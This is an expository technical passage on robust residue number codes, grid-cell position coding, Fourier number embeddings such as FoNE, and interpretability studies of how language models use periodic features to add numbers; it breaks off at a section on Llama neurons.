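A single error limit for all residues doesn't suit angles well, because the same angle error is more steps on a circle with a longer period. An error of 9° is 1.75 steps on a circle of period 70 but 3.25 steps on one of period 130. Although 3.25 is above the limit of 2.5, the quotients are still correct for any angle error below 9°, because the two errors add up to less than 5 steps and the difference between the residues rounds correctly.

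Guo and Xia (2026), in *Exact Dynamic Range–Robustness Tradeoff for Chinese Remainder Theorem*, solve the general problem for whole-number errors, with a separate limit for each residue. They call two integers ambiguous if errors within the limits can give them the same residues although their quotients differ. The range is then the first integer that is ambiguous with a smaller one. For the moduli 6, 9 and 15, which have a range of 90 without errors, the theorem gives these values:

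| Error limit mod 6 | Error limit mod 9 | Error limit mod 15 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

In the first row, the range ends at 18 because errors of one step can make 18 indistinguishable from 2, although the two integers are 16 apart. The residues of 18 are (0, 0, 3) and those of 2 are (2, 2, 2), and such errors can turn both into (1, 1, 2).

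The table also shows that the largest error limit doesn't determine the range. An error of two steps reduces the range far more on the modulus 6 than on 9 or 15. Part of this drop comes from the strict definition of success. The range ends at 6 because 6 can be confused with 4, two steps away. This counts as a failure because the modulus 6 fits once into 6 but not into 4.

Guo and Xia prove that, for a fixed range, a finite list of smallest harmful error limits determines which errors are tolerable. Allowing more error on one circle may therefore require allowing less on another.

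### Extra moduli and arbitrary errors

Noise can also ruin one residue and leave the others intact. Engineers protect against this with redundant residue number systems, which add moduli without extending the range. For example, the moduli 7, 13, 17 and 19 can represent 29,393 integers, but a system might use only those from 0 to 90.

Any two of these moduli are enough to identify an integer up to 90, so two different integers in this reduced range share at most one of the four residues. The residues of 10, for example, are (3, 10, 10, 10). If one of them is wrong, by any amount, the other three still match 10, while every other integer matches at most two. Choosing the integer with the most matches therefore always corrects a single error.

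But if every residue is off by one step, the list could become (4, 9, 11, 9). None of these residues match 10, while two match 28 and two match 74. Redundant codes need most residues to be exactly right, whereas the robust theorem allows all of them to be slightly wrong.

### Decoding by the best total match

Rounding each angle to the nearest residue before reconstruction discards information, because an angle halfway between two residues is much less reliable than one that is almost exactly on a residue. An alternative is to keep the angles and compare them with those of every candidate integer. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, choose the candidate x with the largest value of

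cos(2π(x/T₁ − φ₁)) + … + cos(2π(x/T_m − φ_m))

where T₁, …, T_m are the periods and φ₁, …, φ_m are the noisy phases as fractions of a turn. Without noise, this is the score that networks for modular addition compute, with the phases of a + b in place of φ. Adding cosines and taking the highest score is therefore also a way of correcting errors.

Statistics offers a reason to add cosines rather than some other measure of closeness. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2013), in *Multi-Scale Codes in the Nervous System*, derive the probability of each position x given the activity of noisy neurons. They assume that the neurons fire independently, that their preferred phases cover each circle evenly, and that their responses have a particular bell-like shape. The probability is then proportional to

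exp(κ₁cos(2π(x − μ₁)/T₁) + … + κ_m cos(2π(x − μ_m)/T_m))

where μ is the position that best fits the neurons of one period and κ measures how reliable they are. The highest weighted sum of cosines therefore belongs to the most probable position. After softmax, a network whose scores are sums of cosines gives its candidates probabilities of exactly this form.

But the cosine sum isn't the best choice for every kind of noise. In the example with four moduli, a single error turned the list for 10 into (4, 10, 10, 10). Counting matches gives the correct answer, 10. The cosine sum gives the wrong answer, 11, because it is 3.62 for 10 and 3.76 for 11. Under this measure, three small errors on the longer periods are more likely than one error of 51° on the circle of period 7.

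No decoder can make up for missing redundancy either. With only the residues (4, 10) for 7 and 13, candidate 88 scores 2, the maximum. If the candidates stop at 11, then 11 wins with a score of 1.89, against 1.62 for the correct answer. The smaller range rules out the distant wrong answer, but separating neighbouring candidates would take more circles or less noise.

More circles help because the correct answer's score grows faster than the noise. If the phase errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60°, the correct answer scores an average of 0.58 per circle. A wrong answer whose angles are effectively random has an average total score of 0, with a typical fluctuation of √(m/2) for m circles. The correct answer's average total is therefore 2.9 with 5 circles, where the typical fluctuation is 1.6, and 58 with 100 circles, where it is 7.

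Zlokapa and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the number of periods needed to keep the probability of an error below ε:

m ≈ e^(aσ²) · (1 + 2σ²) · log(1/ε)

where σ is the noise level and a is a constant. Making errors rarer is cheap, since ε enters only through its logarithm, but the number of periods rises exponentially with σ².

The neurons that do the decoding are noisy too. Zlokapa and colleagues prove that a network can still compute any logical formula with arbitrarily few errors if the noise in each neuron and the failure rate of its connections stay below certain thresholds. Their construction decodes and re-encodes the values after each step, so errors don't build up. In their simulations with 10 periods and 3,000 copies of each component, the thresholds were above the noise levels they took from measurements of biological neurons. They did not test whether a brain uses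 such a construction.

### Grid cells

The brain research behind this work began with measurements of grid cells, neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation. Each grid cell fires whenever the rat is at any corner of an imaginary triangular grid on the floor. The grids of neighbouring cells have the same spacing and differ only in position. Together, these cells encode the rat's position as a phase, as a circle does for an integer. The measured spacings ranged from about 30 to 70 cm.

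Burak, Brookings and Fiete (2006) proposed in *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system* that grid cells form a residue number system, with the spacings as moduli and the phases as residues. As with residues, each group of cells that shares a spacing can update its phase independently when the rat moves. The comparison isn't exact, because the spacings are real numbers, not coprime integers, and the noise in each phase is roughly a constant fraction of the spacing.

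No theorem gave the range under these conditions, so Burak and colleagues computed it numerically. They assumed 12 spacings from 30 to 74 cm and phases accurate to a fifth of a period. The phases then identified positions in an area of about 2 by 2 km with a resolution of 6 cm. This would require roughly 50,000 neurons, compared with about 10 billion if each cell fired at only one place. The calculated range grew exponentially with the number of spacings, as it does with coprime moduli. *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008), a peer-reviewed follow-up, also concluded that the range is far larger than the individual periods.

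Rats hardly need to represent several square kilometres at this resolution, and Burak and colleagues suggested that the spare range could be used to correct errors. This would trade range for error tolerance, as does using only 12 or 14 of the 91 integers for 7 and 13. They also proposed testing the theory by destroying the cells of one spacing, which should eventually harm position estimates at all scales. If each spacing instead handled its own scale, losing the smallest spacing would harm only the fine detail.

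Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011), in the *Supporting Information* to their study of grid cells, calculated how much the surplus helps. They compared a grid code with a classical code, in which each neuron responds to a single region of the range, and gave both the same number of neurons. Their measure was Fisher information, which describes how strongly the neurons' activity depends on position and sets a lower limit on the error. For neurons with equally wide responses on their own circles, the grid code has the advantage by a factor of

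(L/T)²

where L is the range in use and T is the typical period. The range available to a grid code grows exponentially with the number of periods, so L can grow exponentially too while remaining far below the maximum. The advantage in precision then grows exponentially as well. Some periods must contribute to ruling out distant positions, however, so the code gives up part of its local precision.

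They illustrated the difference by putting images through 20 rounds of added noise and decoding. Each pixel was a number from 0 to 255, and the grid code had 18 periods from 10 to 78, with a phase noise of a tenth of a turn. The classical code left the images badly degraded, while the grid code kept them close to the originals. These settings imply a typical error of about 6 brightness levels per round for the classical code. For the grid code, it could be as low as 0.6 if decoding uses all the phases optimally and makes no distant errors. Even then, many pixels would be off by one level or more.

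The exponential gain also depends on the periods. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) showed in theory that precision can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if each neuron is unreliable. In their nested code, each new period is shorter than the last but still several times larger than the remaining uncertainty. The ratio of the period to that uncertainty is called the safety factor.

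In simulations from *Multi-Scale Codes in the Nervous System* with three-dimensional positions and 512 neurons per period, each new period reduced the error more than tenfold when the safety factor was 6. When the factor was 5, the third period brought no further improvement, because in some trials the waves added up at the wrong place and produced a very large error. Fisher information does not capture such errors because it describes only the neighbourhood of the correct position. According to *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, Fisher information can greatly overestimate the precision of neurons with several peaks.

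Shared noise could be another problem, since errors that affect many neurons at once don't average out. Mathis and colleagues measured it in recordings from rodents. The noise correlation reached 0.8 in pairs of cells with the same spacing and aligned grids, and it fell quickly as the grids became less similar. When they added such correlations to their model, precision was lower but still grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

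The exact periods matter less when there is noise. In *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018) derived an upper limit on the range and found that the range is extremely sensitive to the choice of periods when there is no noise. With noise and a realistic number of periods, even randomly chosen periods came close to the optimum. This fits McCracken and colleagues' result that random frequencies are usually good enough for modular addition.

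It is uncertain whether animals decode their position this way. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, a 2026 review, still cites modelling studies for the claim that several grids identify a unique position. *Size Matters* summarizes recordings showing that the errors of grid cells accumulate as an animal moves and shrink near the walls of its enclosure. But the animal could be correcting these errors by seeing or touching the wall, so the recordings aren't evidence that the phases correct one another.

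### Residue arithmetic with long vectors

Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues (2023) turned the same principle into a method of computation in *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation*. Their method, residue hyperdimensional computing, represents an integer as a vector of hundreds or thousands of angles. For the modulus 7, each angle turns by a randomly chosen multiple of 360/7 degrees each time the integer increases by 1. The vector for the modulus 13 is built the same way from multiples of 360/13 degrees, and adding the two angles in each position combines the vectors into one.

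After this step, each entry of the combined vector has a random frequency, with every whole number from 0 to 90 equally likely. An entry that turns by k₁/7 of a circle for one modulus and k₂/13 for the other turns by (13k₁ + 7k₂)/91 in total. Kymn and colleagues compare two integers by taking the inner product of their vectors, which is the average cosine of the angle differences. Finding the stored vector with the largest inner product is therefore the same as adding cosines over many random frequencies and taking the highest score. With 1,024 entries, the correct integer scores 1 and a wrong one typically scores within a few hundredths of 0.

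Addition needs no decoding, because adding the angles of two vectors entry by entry gives the vector of the sum. Kymn and colleagues prove this algebraically, and also prove that a second operation gives the vector of the product if the moduli are prime and the separate vectors for each modulus are available.

Comparing a vector with every possible integer takes a lot of computation when the range is large. Kymn and colleagues use a resonator network, an iterative method that splits the combined vector back into one vector per modulus. For each modulus in turn, the network removes the angles of its guesses for the other residues, then finds the stored vector that best matches what remains. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, it needs 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 stored vectors instead of 105.

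Kymn and colleagues used simulations, not a proof, to estimate how large a range the method can handle. They defined capacity as the largest range at which decoding is at least 95% accurate, so up to one decoded integer in twenty can be wrong at that limit. With two moduli, capacity grew roughly with the square of the vector length and exceeded 2 million at 4,096 entries. Using more moduli reduced capacity at a given length but required fewer stored vectors. When they added random errors to the angles of vectors with 512 entries, capacity declined gradually and remained high even with strong noise.

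## Pairing a rough magnitude with exact digits

The answer to 36 + 59 ends in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15, and a rough estimate might put it near 92. Together these facts give 95, the only number ending in 5 that lies within 5 of 92. A network can add in the same way if it pairs a circle of short period with a magnitude code, a component that represents a number's approximate size. The magnitude code narrows the answer to a range, and the position on the circle determines which integer in that range is correct.

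A rough estimate of the answer protects against noise by ruling out distant wrong answers, as a reduced range does. But the window of answers the estimate allows moves with the correct answer, so the full range remains available.

### The window rule

If m is the estimate and r is the residue for period T, the answer is

x = r + T · round((m − r)/T)

where "round" gives the nearest whole number. In other words, x is the integer closest to m among those with residue r. For 36 + 59, T is 10 and r is 5. With an estimate of 92, (92 − 5)/10 is 8.7, which rounds to 9, so x is 5 + 90 = 95. With an estimate of 89, the quotient is 8.4, which rounds to 8, so x is 85.

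The estimate of 89 fails because it is 6 too low, and the rule only works for errors smaller than T/2, which is 5 here. If the correct answer is r + qT and the estimate m has error e, then (m − r)/T equals q + e/T, which rounds to q as long as e is between −T/2 and T/2. Within those limits the result is exact, so a better estimate wouldn't improve it.

If the residue is correct but the estimate is off by more than T/2, the answer is wrong by a multiple of T. With T = 10 and a true answer of 95, an estimate of 69 gives 65, which has the correct last digit but is 30 too low. A wrong residue usually causes a small error. If r is 6 instead of 5 and the estimate is 92, the answer is 96.

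Errors in the estimate and the residue can interact near the edge of the window. With an estimate of 90.5, the correct residue still gives 95, but a residue of 6 gives 86 rather than 96. An error of ten does not prove that a network uses this rule, because a network that adds digit by digit and drops the carry would also answer 85.

### How long the short period should be

With a longer period T, the magnitude estimate can be less accurate, but neighbouring integers are closer together on the circle. The phase error must be less than half the spacing between neighbours, or 180/T degrees, to identify the residue.

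| Period T | Tolerated error of the estimate | Tolerated error of the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 1 | below 90° |
| 10 | below 5 | below 18° |
| 100 | below 50 | below 1.8° |

A chain of circles avoids choosing between the two, because each circle can supply the estimate for the next shorter one. Suppose the phases for periods 100 and 10 are each off by at most 15°, which is 4.2 steps on the longer circle and 0.42 on the shorter one. The rule picks the correct ten if the two errors differ by less than 5, and here they differ by at most 4.6. Rounding to the nearest integer then removes the remaining error of at most 0.42.

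If each period is ρ times the next, each step from one period to the next tolerates phase errors below 180/(ρ + 1) degrees. For periods 100 and 10, this limit is 16.4°. For periods 100, 50, 20, 10, 5 and 2, the largest ratio is 2.5, so the limit rises to 51°. The four extra periods leave the range at 100 but allow about three times as much phase error.

### Six nested periods

A network that adds cosines and outputs the candidate with the highest score uses all the circles at once instead of one after another. The table shows how a candidate's score depends on its distance from the correct answer, for the same six periods with equal weights.

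| Distance from the answer | Period 100 alone | Periods 2, 5, 10 | Periods 20, 50, 100 | All six | Lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1.000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 2.94 | 3.06 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.50 | 2.77 | 3.27 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 0.951 | −1.00 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 5.24 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 3.00 | 0.12 | 3.12 | 2.88 |
| 20 | 0.309 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 | **2.50** |
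| 40 | −0.809 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 | **2.50** |
| 50 | −1.000 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0 |

Period 100 alone separates neighbouring integers by 0.002, while all six periods together separate them by 2.94. Nearly all of that comes from the three short periods, with period 2 contributing 2.00. The short periods can't distinguish integers that differ by 10, 20 or 40, so the long ones have to.

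Each long period is ten times a short one, so a distance of 20 lowers the score from the long periods exactly as much as a distance of 2 lowers the score from the short ones. Within each group, the highest-scoring wrong answers are two and four units away, where a unit is 1 for the short periods and 10 for the long ones. For candidates 2 or 4 away, the long periods also lower the score a little. Candidates 20 or 40 away get the full score from the short periods, so they are the highest-scoring wrong answers overall, 2.5 below the correct answer. Integers 100 apart tie exactly, and only a further magnitude code or a longer period can separate them.

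The link between a failed component and the type of error becomes more specific with six periods. Removing any one of them leaves the correct answer in the lead, but by less, and the strongest rival depends on which period is missing:

| Period removed | Distance of the strongest wrong answer | Lead over it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.69 |
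| 100 | 40 | 0.69 |

With some noise in the scores, a network without period 2 would therefore tend to be off by 1, and a network without period 50 would tend to be off by 20. Removing a whole group has a larger effect. Without periods 20, 50 and 100, all candidates with the correct last digit get the same score. Without periods 2, 5 and 10, the correct answer scores only 0.06 higher than its neighbours.

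### Nested or coprime periods

If range is all that matters, coprime periods use the circles better. The six nested periods have a product of 10 million but distinguish only 100 integers, because their least common multiple is 100. The coprime periods 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 distinguish 255,255 integers.

The difference in range is small if the nested code uses only powers of ten. The nested periods 10 and 100 distinguish 100 integers with a margin of 0.19, while the coprime periods 10 and 11 distinguish 110 with a margin of 0.16. Adding period 1,000 to the nested pair multiplies the range by ten and leaves the margin at 0.19.

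The same phase error causes a smaller mistake with the nested pair. An error of 36° on the circle of period 10 is one step, which changes the answer by 1 with periods 10 and 100, but by at least 11 with periods 10 and 11.

The full set of six periods is also redundant. Without period 100, it still distinguishes 100 integers, because periods 20 and 50 together repeat only after 100 steps. Coprime periods lack this redundancy unless some of their range is left unused.

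Nested periods also suit decimal notation. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit directly, and the circle of period 100 gives the last two. With the moduli 7 and 13, finding either decimal digit requires both residues.

### FoNE, a nested code built by hand

In their work on GPT-2-XL, Zhou and colleagues found a similar mix of periods in the number embeddings of several pre-trained language models. In *FoNE* (Fourier Number Embedding, 2026), Zhou, Fu and colleagues build such a code by hand instead of leaving it to training. FoNE gives each digit of a number one cosine and one sine. Their periods are powers of ten, with 10 for the ones digit, 100 for the tens digit and so on, and shorter periods for decimal places. For 4.17, the periods are 10, 1 and 0.1, and the cosine and sine pairs encode the remainders 4.17, 0.17 and 0.07.

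The longest circle would be enough in theory, but its margin is so small that Zhou and colleagues include the shorter ones too. FoNE has no separate magnitude code, so the longest circles have to supply the rough size.

Ordinary language models split long numbers into several tokens, the units of text that they process. FoNE represents every number as a single token. To form the token's vector, it pads the number's cosines and sines with zeros and adds a learned vector that all numbers share.

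To produce a number, the decoder reads the model's final activations two at a time, one pair per digit. It compares each pair with ten fixed points, which represent the digits 0 to 9 on a circle of period 10, and picks the best match. For 18 + 64 = 82, the first pair should match 2 and the second 8. A seven-digit answer takes 70 comparisons, whereas scoring every possible answer would take 10 million.

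Adding the angles on each circle separately doesn't entirely remove the carry. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, show that the phase on each circle also includes the lower digits. For 36 + 59, the phases at period 100 add up to 342°, which is halfway between the decoder's angles for the digits 9 (324°) and 0 (360°).

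The network therefore has to use the last digit to find the tens digit. Subtracting the phase of 5, which is 18° at period 100, leaves 324°, the correct position for the digit 9. This is the same subtraction as m − r in the window rule. A network trained with FoNE has to learn this subtraction, because neither the input code nor the decoder performs it.

### Accuracy and training data

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with about 38 million parameters from scratch and compared FoNE with three other number formats. One uses a token per digit, another uses Llama 3.2's tokens, which hold up to three digits, and the third, xVal, multiplies a single learned vector by the number's value. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for decimal addition with six-digit numbers, subtraction with five-digit numbers, and multiplication.

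| Number format | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100 | 100 | 98.56 |
| One token per digit | 99.85 | 99.71 | 81.21 |
| Llama 3.2 tokens | 97.94 | 91.66 | 8.05 |
| xVal | 0.44 | 3.41 | 0 |

xVal uses a magnitude code without circles. Its predictions follow the correct values fairly closely, because training minimizes the squared error, but rounding them almost never gives the right number.

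The largest difference was in the amount of training data. For decimal addition, FoNE reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 examples, while the two token-based formats needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. With 51,200 examples, FoNE made no errors on the test set. It also outperformed a one-billion-parameter Llama model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same task.

The test set for addition contained 200,000 sums. If a network gets all of them right, its error rate is probably below about 1 in 67,000. But numbers with up to six digits form about 500 billion pairs, so the network could still get millions of sums wrong.

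The evidence for multiplication is less consistent. Zhou and colleagues report perfect accuracy for three-digit multiplication, but multiplication accuracy in their ablations ranges from 99.91% to 99.99%.

### Which periods FoNE needs

Zhou and colleagues tested the choice of periods by replacing the circle for each digit with other circles. Using periods 2, 5 and 10 for each digit gave almost the same accuracy as period 10 alone. Using only period 5 reduced accuracy to about 1.5% for addition and 4.6% for subtraction.

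On a circle of period 5, digits that differ by 5 share a point, so the decoder can't tell 2 from 7. The errors follow this pattern exactly. For example, the network answered 934.030 instead of 934.585, with each of the last three digits off by 5. If each of six digits has a 50% chance of being right, the whole number is right in 1 of 64 cases, or 1.56%. The measured accuracies were 1.52% for decimal addition and 1.55% for integer addition, so this ambiguity explains nearly all of the failures.

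Period 7 did even worse on integer addition, at 0.02% accuracy, although fewer digits share a point on its circle. Because 10 is not a multiple of 7, a number's position on that circle doesn't directly give its last digit. For example, 5, 15 and 25 sit at three different points.

A separate test varied the base from 7 to 13. Base 12, for example, has periods 12, 144 and so on. Only base 10 reached 100% on addition, after four passes through the training data. Bases 11 and 12 reached 99.99% and 99.78% after 50 passes, but were much worse at multiplication. A base larger than 10 gives every decimal digit its own point, so addition remains possible, but the network has to convert between bases.

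Base 13 reached only 1.06% accuracy on addition. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to digits being harder to distinguish when the base is too large. But neighbouring digits are 30° apart in base 12 and 27.7° apart in base 13, which seems too small a change to explain such low accuracy. Another possible explanation is a failed training run.

Angles also worked better than storing each digit as a number, such as 567 as the list [5, 6, 7]. Storing digits this way reached 99.3% after 100 passes, while FoNE did better after six. Layers in a transformer rescale their inputs, which makes lists such as [8, 8, 8] and [9, 9, 9] almost identical. Angles avoid this problem because rescaling a point on a circle changes its distance from the centre but not its angle.

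### Long numbers and wider ranges

The standard 64-bit number format represents only about 15 decimal digits accurately, which limits FoNE's precision. For a longer number, rounding would corrupt the phases on the short circles. Zhou and colleagues therefore split long numbers into groups of five digits and encode each group separately, but keep the whole number in one token.

An eight-layer transformer using this method for 60-digit addition averaged 97.42% accuracy across input lengths. On the project's website, Zhou and colleagues report 98.4% for numbers with up to 50 digits. Neither result amounts to exact arithmetic. Each group wraps round at 100,000, so the sum of two groups doesn't show whether there is a carry into the next one. The network has to compute the carry from the inputs, and a carry may affect several groups in a row.

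An encoder can handle a wide range of numbers by including an explicit magnitude code. The encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) combines power-of-ten periods from 0.001 to 10¹² with a term based on the logarithm of the number. An error of 0.01 in a base-10 logarithm changes a number by about 2.3%. For 95, this is an error of about 2, which is small enough for the circle of period 10. For 95,000, the error is about 2,200, so the window rule would have to start with the circle of period 10,000 and work down.

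FoNE did much worse in tests by Kreitner and colleagues, who developed a competing format called BitTokens. They trained models with 117 million parameters on six numerical tasks and ordinary text together. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from tiny fractions to almost 10¹⁵. Models using FoNE got 76.7% of additions and subtractions exactly right, compared with 96.2% for models using one token per digit and 97.7% for those using BitTokens. Training only on addition and subtraction didn't close the gap between FoNE and the digit tokens. FoNE's data efficiency on six-digit sums therefore doesn't carry over to every range and training setup.

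The gap was wider for multiplication, where FoNE got 16.4% right and BitTokens 97.8%. Adding two numbers adds their angles, but no similarly simple operation on the angles multiplies the numbers. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network has to recover the digits from the circles, multiply them with carries, and convert the result back into angles. They also tried encoding the logarithm of each number on circles, which turns multiplication into addition of angles. But adding numbers then became difficult, and their attempts to combine the two encodings in one model failed.

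Adding FoNE to an existing language model produced a smaller improvement than training with it from scratch. Zhou and colleagues kept the original tokens of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, added FoNE vectors to the tokens that contain numbers, and continued training the model on mathematical text. Accuracy on four-digit addition was 59.0%, compared with 51.4% after the same training without FoNE. On five-digit addition, it was 35.8%, compared with 29.4%.

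## Which periods language models use when they add

FoNE has its periods built in, whereas ordinary language models learn to represent numbers from text. The models that researchers have examined still contain components with periods 2, 5 and 10, along with longer periods or a rough magnitude code. Removing these components causes the kinds of errors expected from their periods. The evidence is stronger for the short periods than for the long ones.

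### Last digits and rough size in GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues gave the first account of this kind in 2024. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". They then multiplied the output of every attention and MLP module by the model's final weight matrix, which shows how much each module raises or lowers the score of each candidate answer.

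For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of all even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 mainly adds waves of periods 5 and 10. Other modules raise the scores of all numbers near 108. A Fourier transform of the scores from the last 15 layers, averaged over the test questions, has clear peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Only the MLPs contribute strong waves with long periods. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the final scores are enough to rank 108 first.

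The period of 2.5 also helps to identify the last digit. Each integer step turns the point by 144°, so it returns to its starting position after five steps, as on a circle of period 5. The two circles visit the same five points in different orders. Periods 5 and 2.5 together make up the full set of frequencies for a modulus of 5, so every wrong remainder scores −1/2 and the correct one leads by 2.5, compared with 0.69 for period 5 alone.

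To test whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the modules' outputs. They set the boundary between low and high frequencies at 50, which is a period of 10.4, so all four short periods counted as high frequencies.

| Modules filtered | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
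| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without any filtering, the model answered 99.7% of the test questions correctly. When the long periods were removed from the MLPs, its answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still correct. When the short periods were removed from the attention modules, its errors were smaller than 6. The window rule predicts this pattern.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention modules mainly determine its last digit. The table supports a less strict division. Removing the short periods from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and removing them from attention alone lowers it by 21, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLPs must therefore also supply information about the last digit, which only becomes important when the attention modules stop supplying it.

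### Where the short periods come from

GPT-2-XL learned the short periods before its extra training on addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from random starting weights, it reached only 94.4% accuracy. Neither its embeddings nor its scores had peaks at short periods, and it often missed the answer by one, as one would expect from a model that encodes only magnitude.

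The smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, benefited more from pre-training. Trained from scratch, it got 54.0% of the sums right. Another version used the number embeddings of a pre-trained model, which stayed fixed during training, while all other weights started at random. It got 100% right in each of five runs. Embeddings learned from ordinary text therefore contain something that makes exact addition much easier to learn. The periods are the obvious candidate, but the experiment transferred whole embeddings, so it doesn't rule out other differences.

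The same peaks appear without extra training. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) four solved examples in the prompt and found periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the outputs of the models' modules. Most of the models' wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 (93% of errors for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2).

The share was 87% for Google's PaLM-2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models use similar features, but they could observe only the models' answers, and dropped carries would cause the same errors.

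### A line and four circles

A helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, combines a circle with a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models represent numbers as a generalized helix, with one line and several circles. They model the activations for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine functions, which are *a* itself and the cosine and sine of its phase for periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

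Their main tests used GPT-J. They ran the model on one sum, a + b, and on a second sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the activations for the first number with their fit for a. If the fit contains the information needed for the addition, the model's score for the answer a + b should rise. The table gives the largest average rise in any layer.

| Replacement for the activations | Rise in the score of a + b |
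|---|---|
| The model's own activations for a | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most, so they are a strong baseline for any nine-part description, but the helix does better. As a control, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, and it had no such effect.

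The line adds little to the circles, probably because the inputs only ran from 0 to 99. A circle of period 100 makes less than one full turn over that range, so it already indicates a number's approximate size.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J combines the two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the candidate answers. They identify this as the Clock algorithm but couldn't show how the MLPs get from the separate angles to the angle of the sum. They suspect the MLPs use the trigonometric identities.

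In GPT-J, the MLPs do most of the addition, while in GPT-2-XL the attention modules seemed to determine the last digit. The two findings may be compatible. Some late attention heads in GPT-J only pass on a sum that earlier MLPs have computed, and their output would still contain the short periods. Zhou and colleagues measured what each module adds to the scores, which doesn't reveal where the model first computed it.

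### A circle for each decimal digit

A model could also represent a number by giving each decimal digit its own circle of period 10. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to find such circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used the numbers up to 2,000, kept 200 for testing, and repeated the search for other bases.

In base 10, the probes read all the digits of a new number correctly 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. Base 5 came next, with 67% and 72%. In every other base from 2 to 14, the rate was at most 16%. A probe reading the whole number from one large circle was right at most 1% of the time.

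Mistral splits numbers into single digits, which could explain why it tends to use base 10. Llama 3 has one token for each number up to 999, so it must have learned about their digits from text.

A digit circle differs slightly from a circle of period 100. From 30 to 39, the tens digit stays at 108°, while the phase for period 100 moves from 108° to 140°.

Probes can't show whether a model uses the digit circles, so Levy and Geva also changed the model's representation of individual digits. In layer 3 of Llama, on prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", they rotated one digit's representation by half a turn, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10 and leave the others unchanged. Rotating the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. The model produced the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Shifting the activations along a line instead worked less than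 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore influence the answer, but the model must also have other information about the number.

Llama's mistakes also suggest that it uses digits. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it chose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94% of the time for the units digit, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. With a good magnitude code, 121 and 821 should be much easier to compare than 121 and 122, so a model can contain information about size without making full use of it.

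### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The sum 36 + 59, which illustrated the window rule, comes from a 2025 study in which Anthropic traced the computation in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with units, also called features, that are easier to interpret, and then traced which of them influenced the answer.

*Circuit Tracing*, a review of the study, describes two types of unit for this sum. One represents a total of roughly 92. The other acts like an entry in a lookup table and responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Units of this second type activate further units that raise the probability of answers ending in 5, which 7 + 8 also activates. The rough total and the last digit then combine to give 95.

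This account doesn't mention angles, but a lookup table for last digits and a set of short-period waves can describe the same activity. If a unit responds only to numbers ending in 5, its response repeats every ten integers, so one can write it as a constant plus waves of periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The periods that Zhou and colleagues found are four of these five.

The substitute used for tracing can reproduce the outputs of the MLPs without computing them in the same way. Anthropic checks its accounts by suppressing or strengthening groups of units in the original model, but these tests are too coarse to confirm each step.

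### 28 neurons in Llama

The most detailed evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that do much of the addition, and found that they fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

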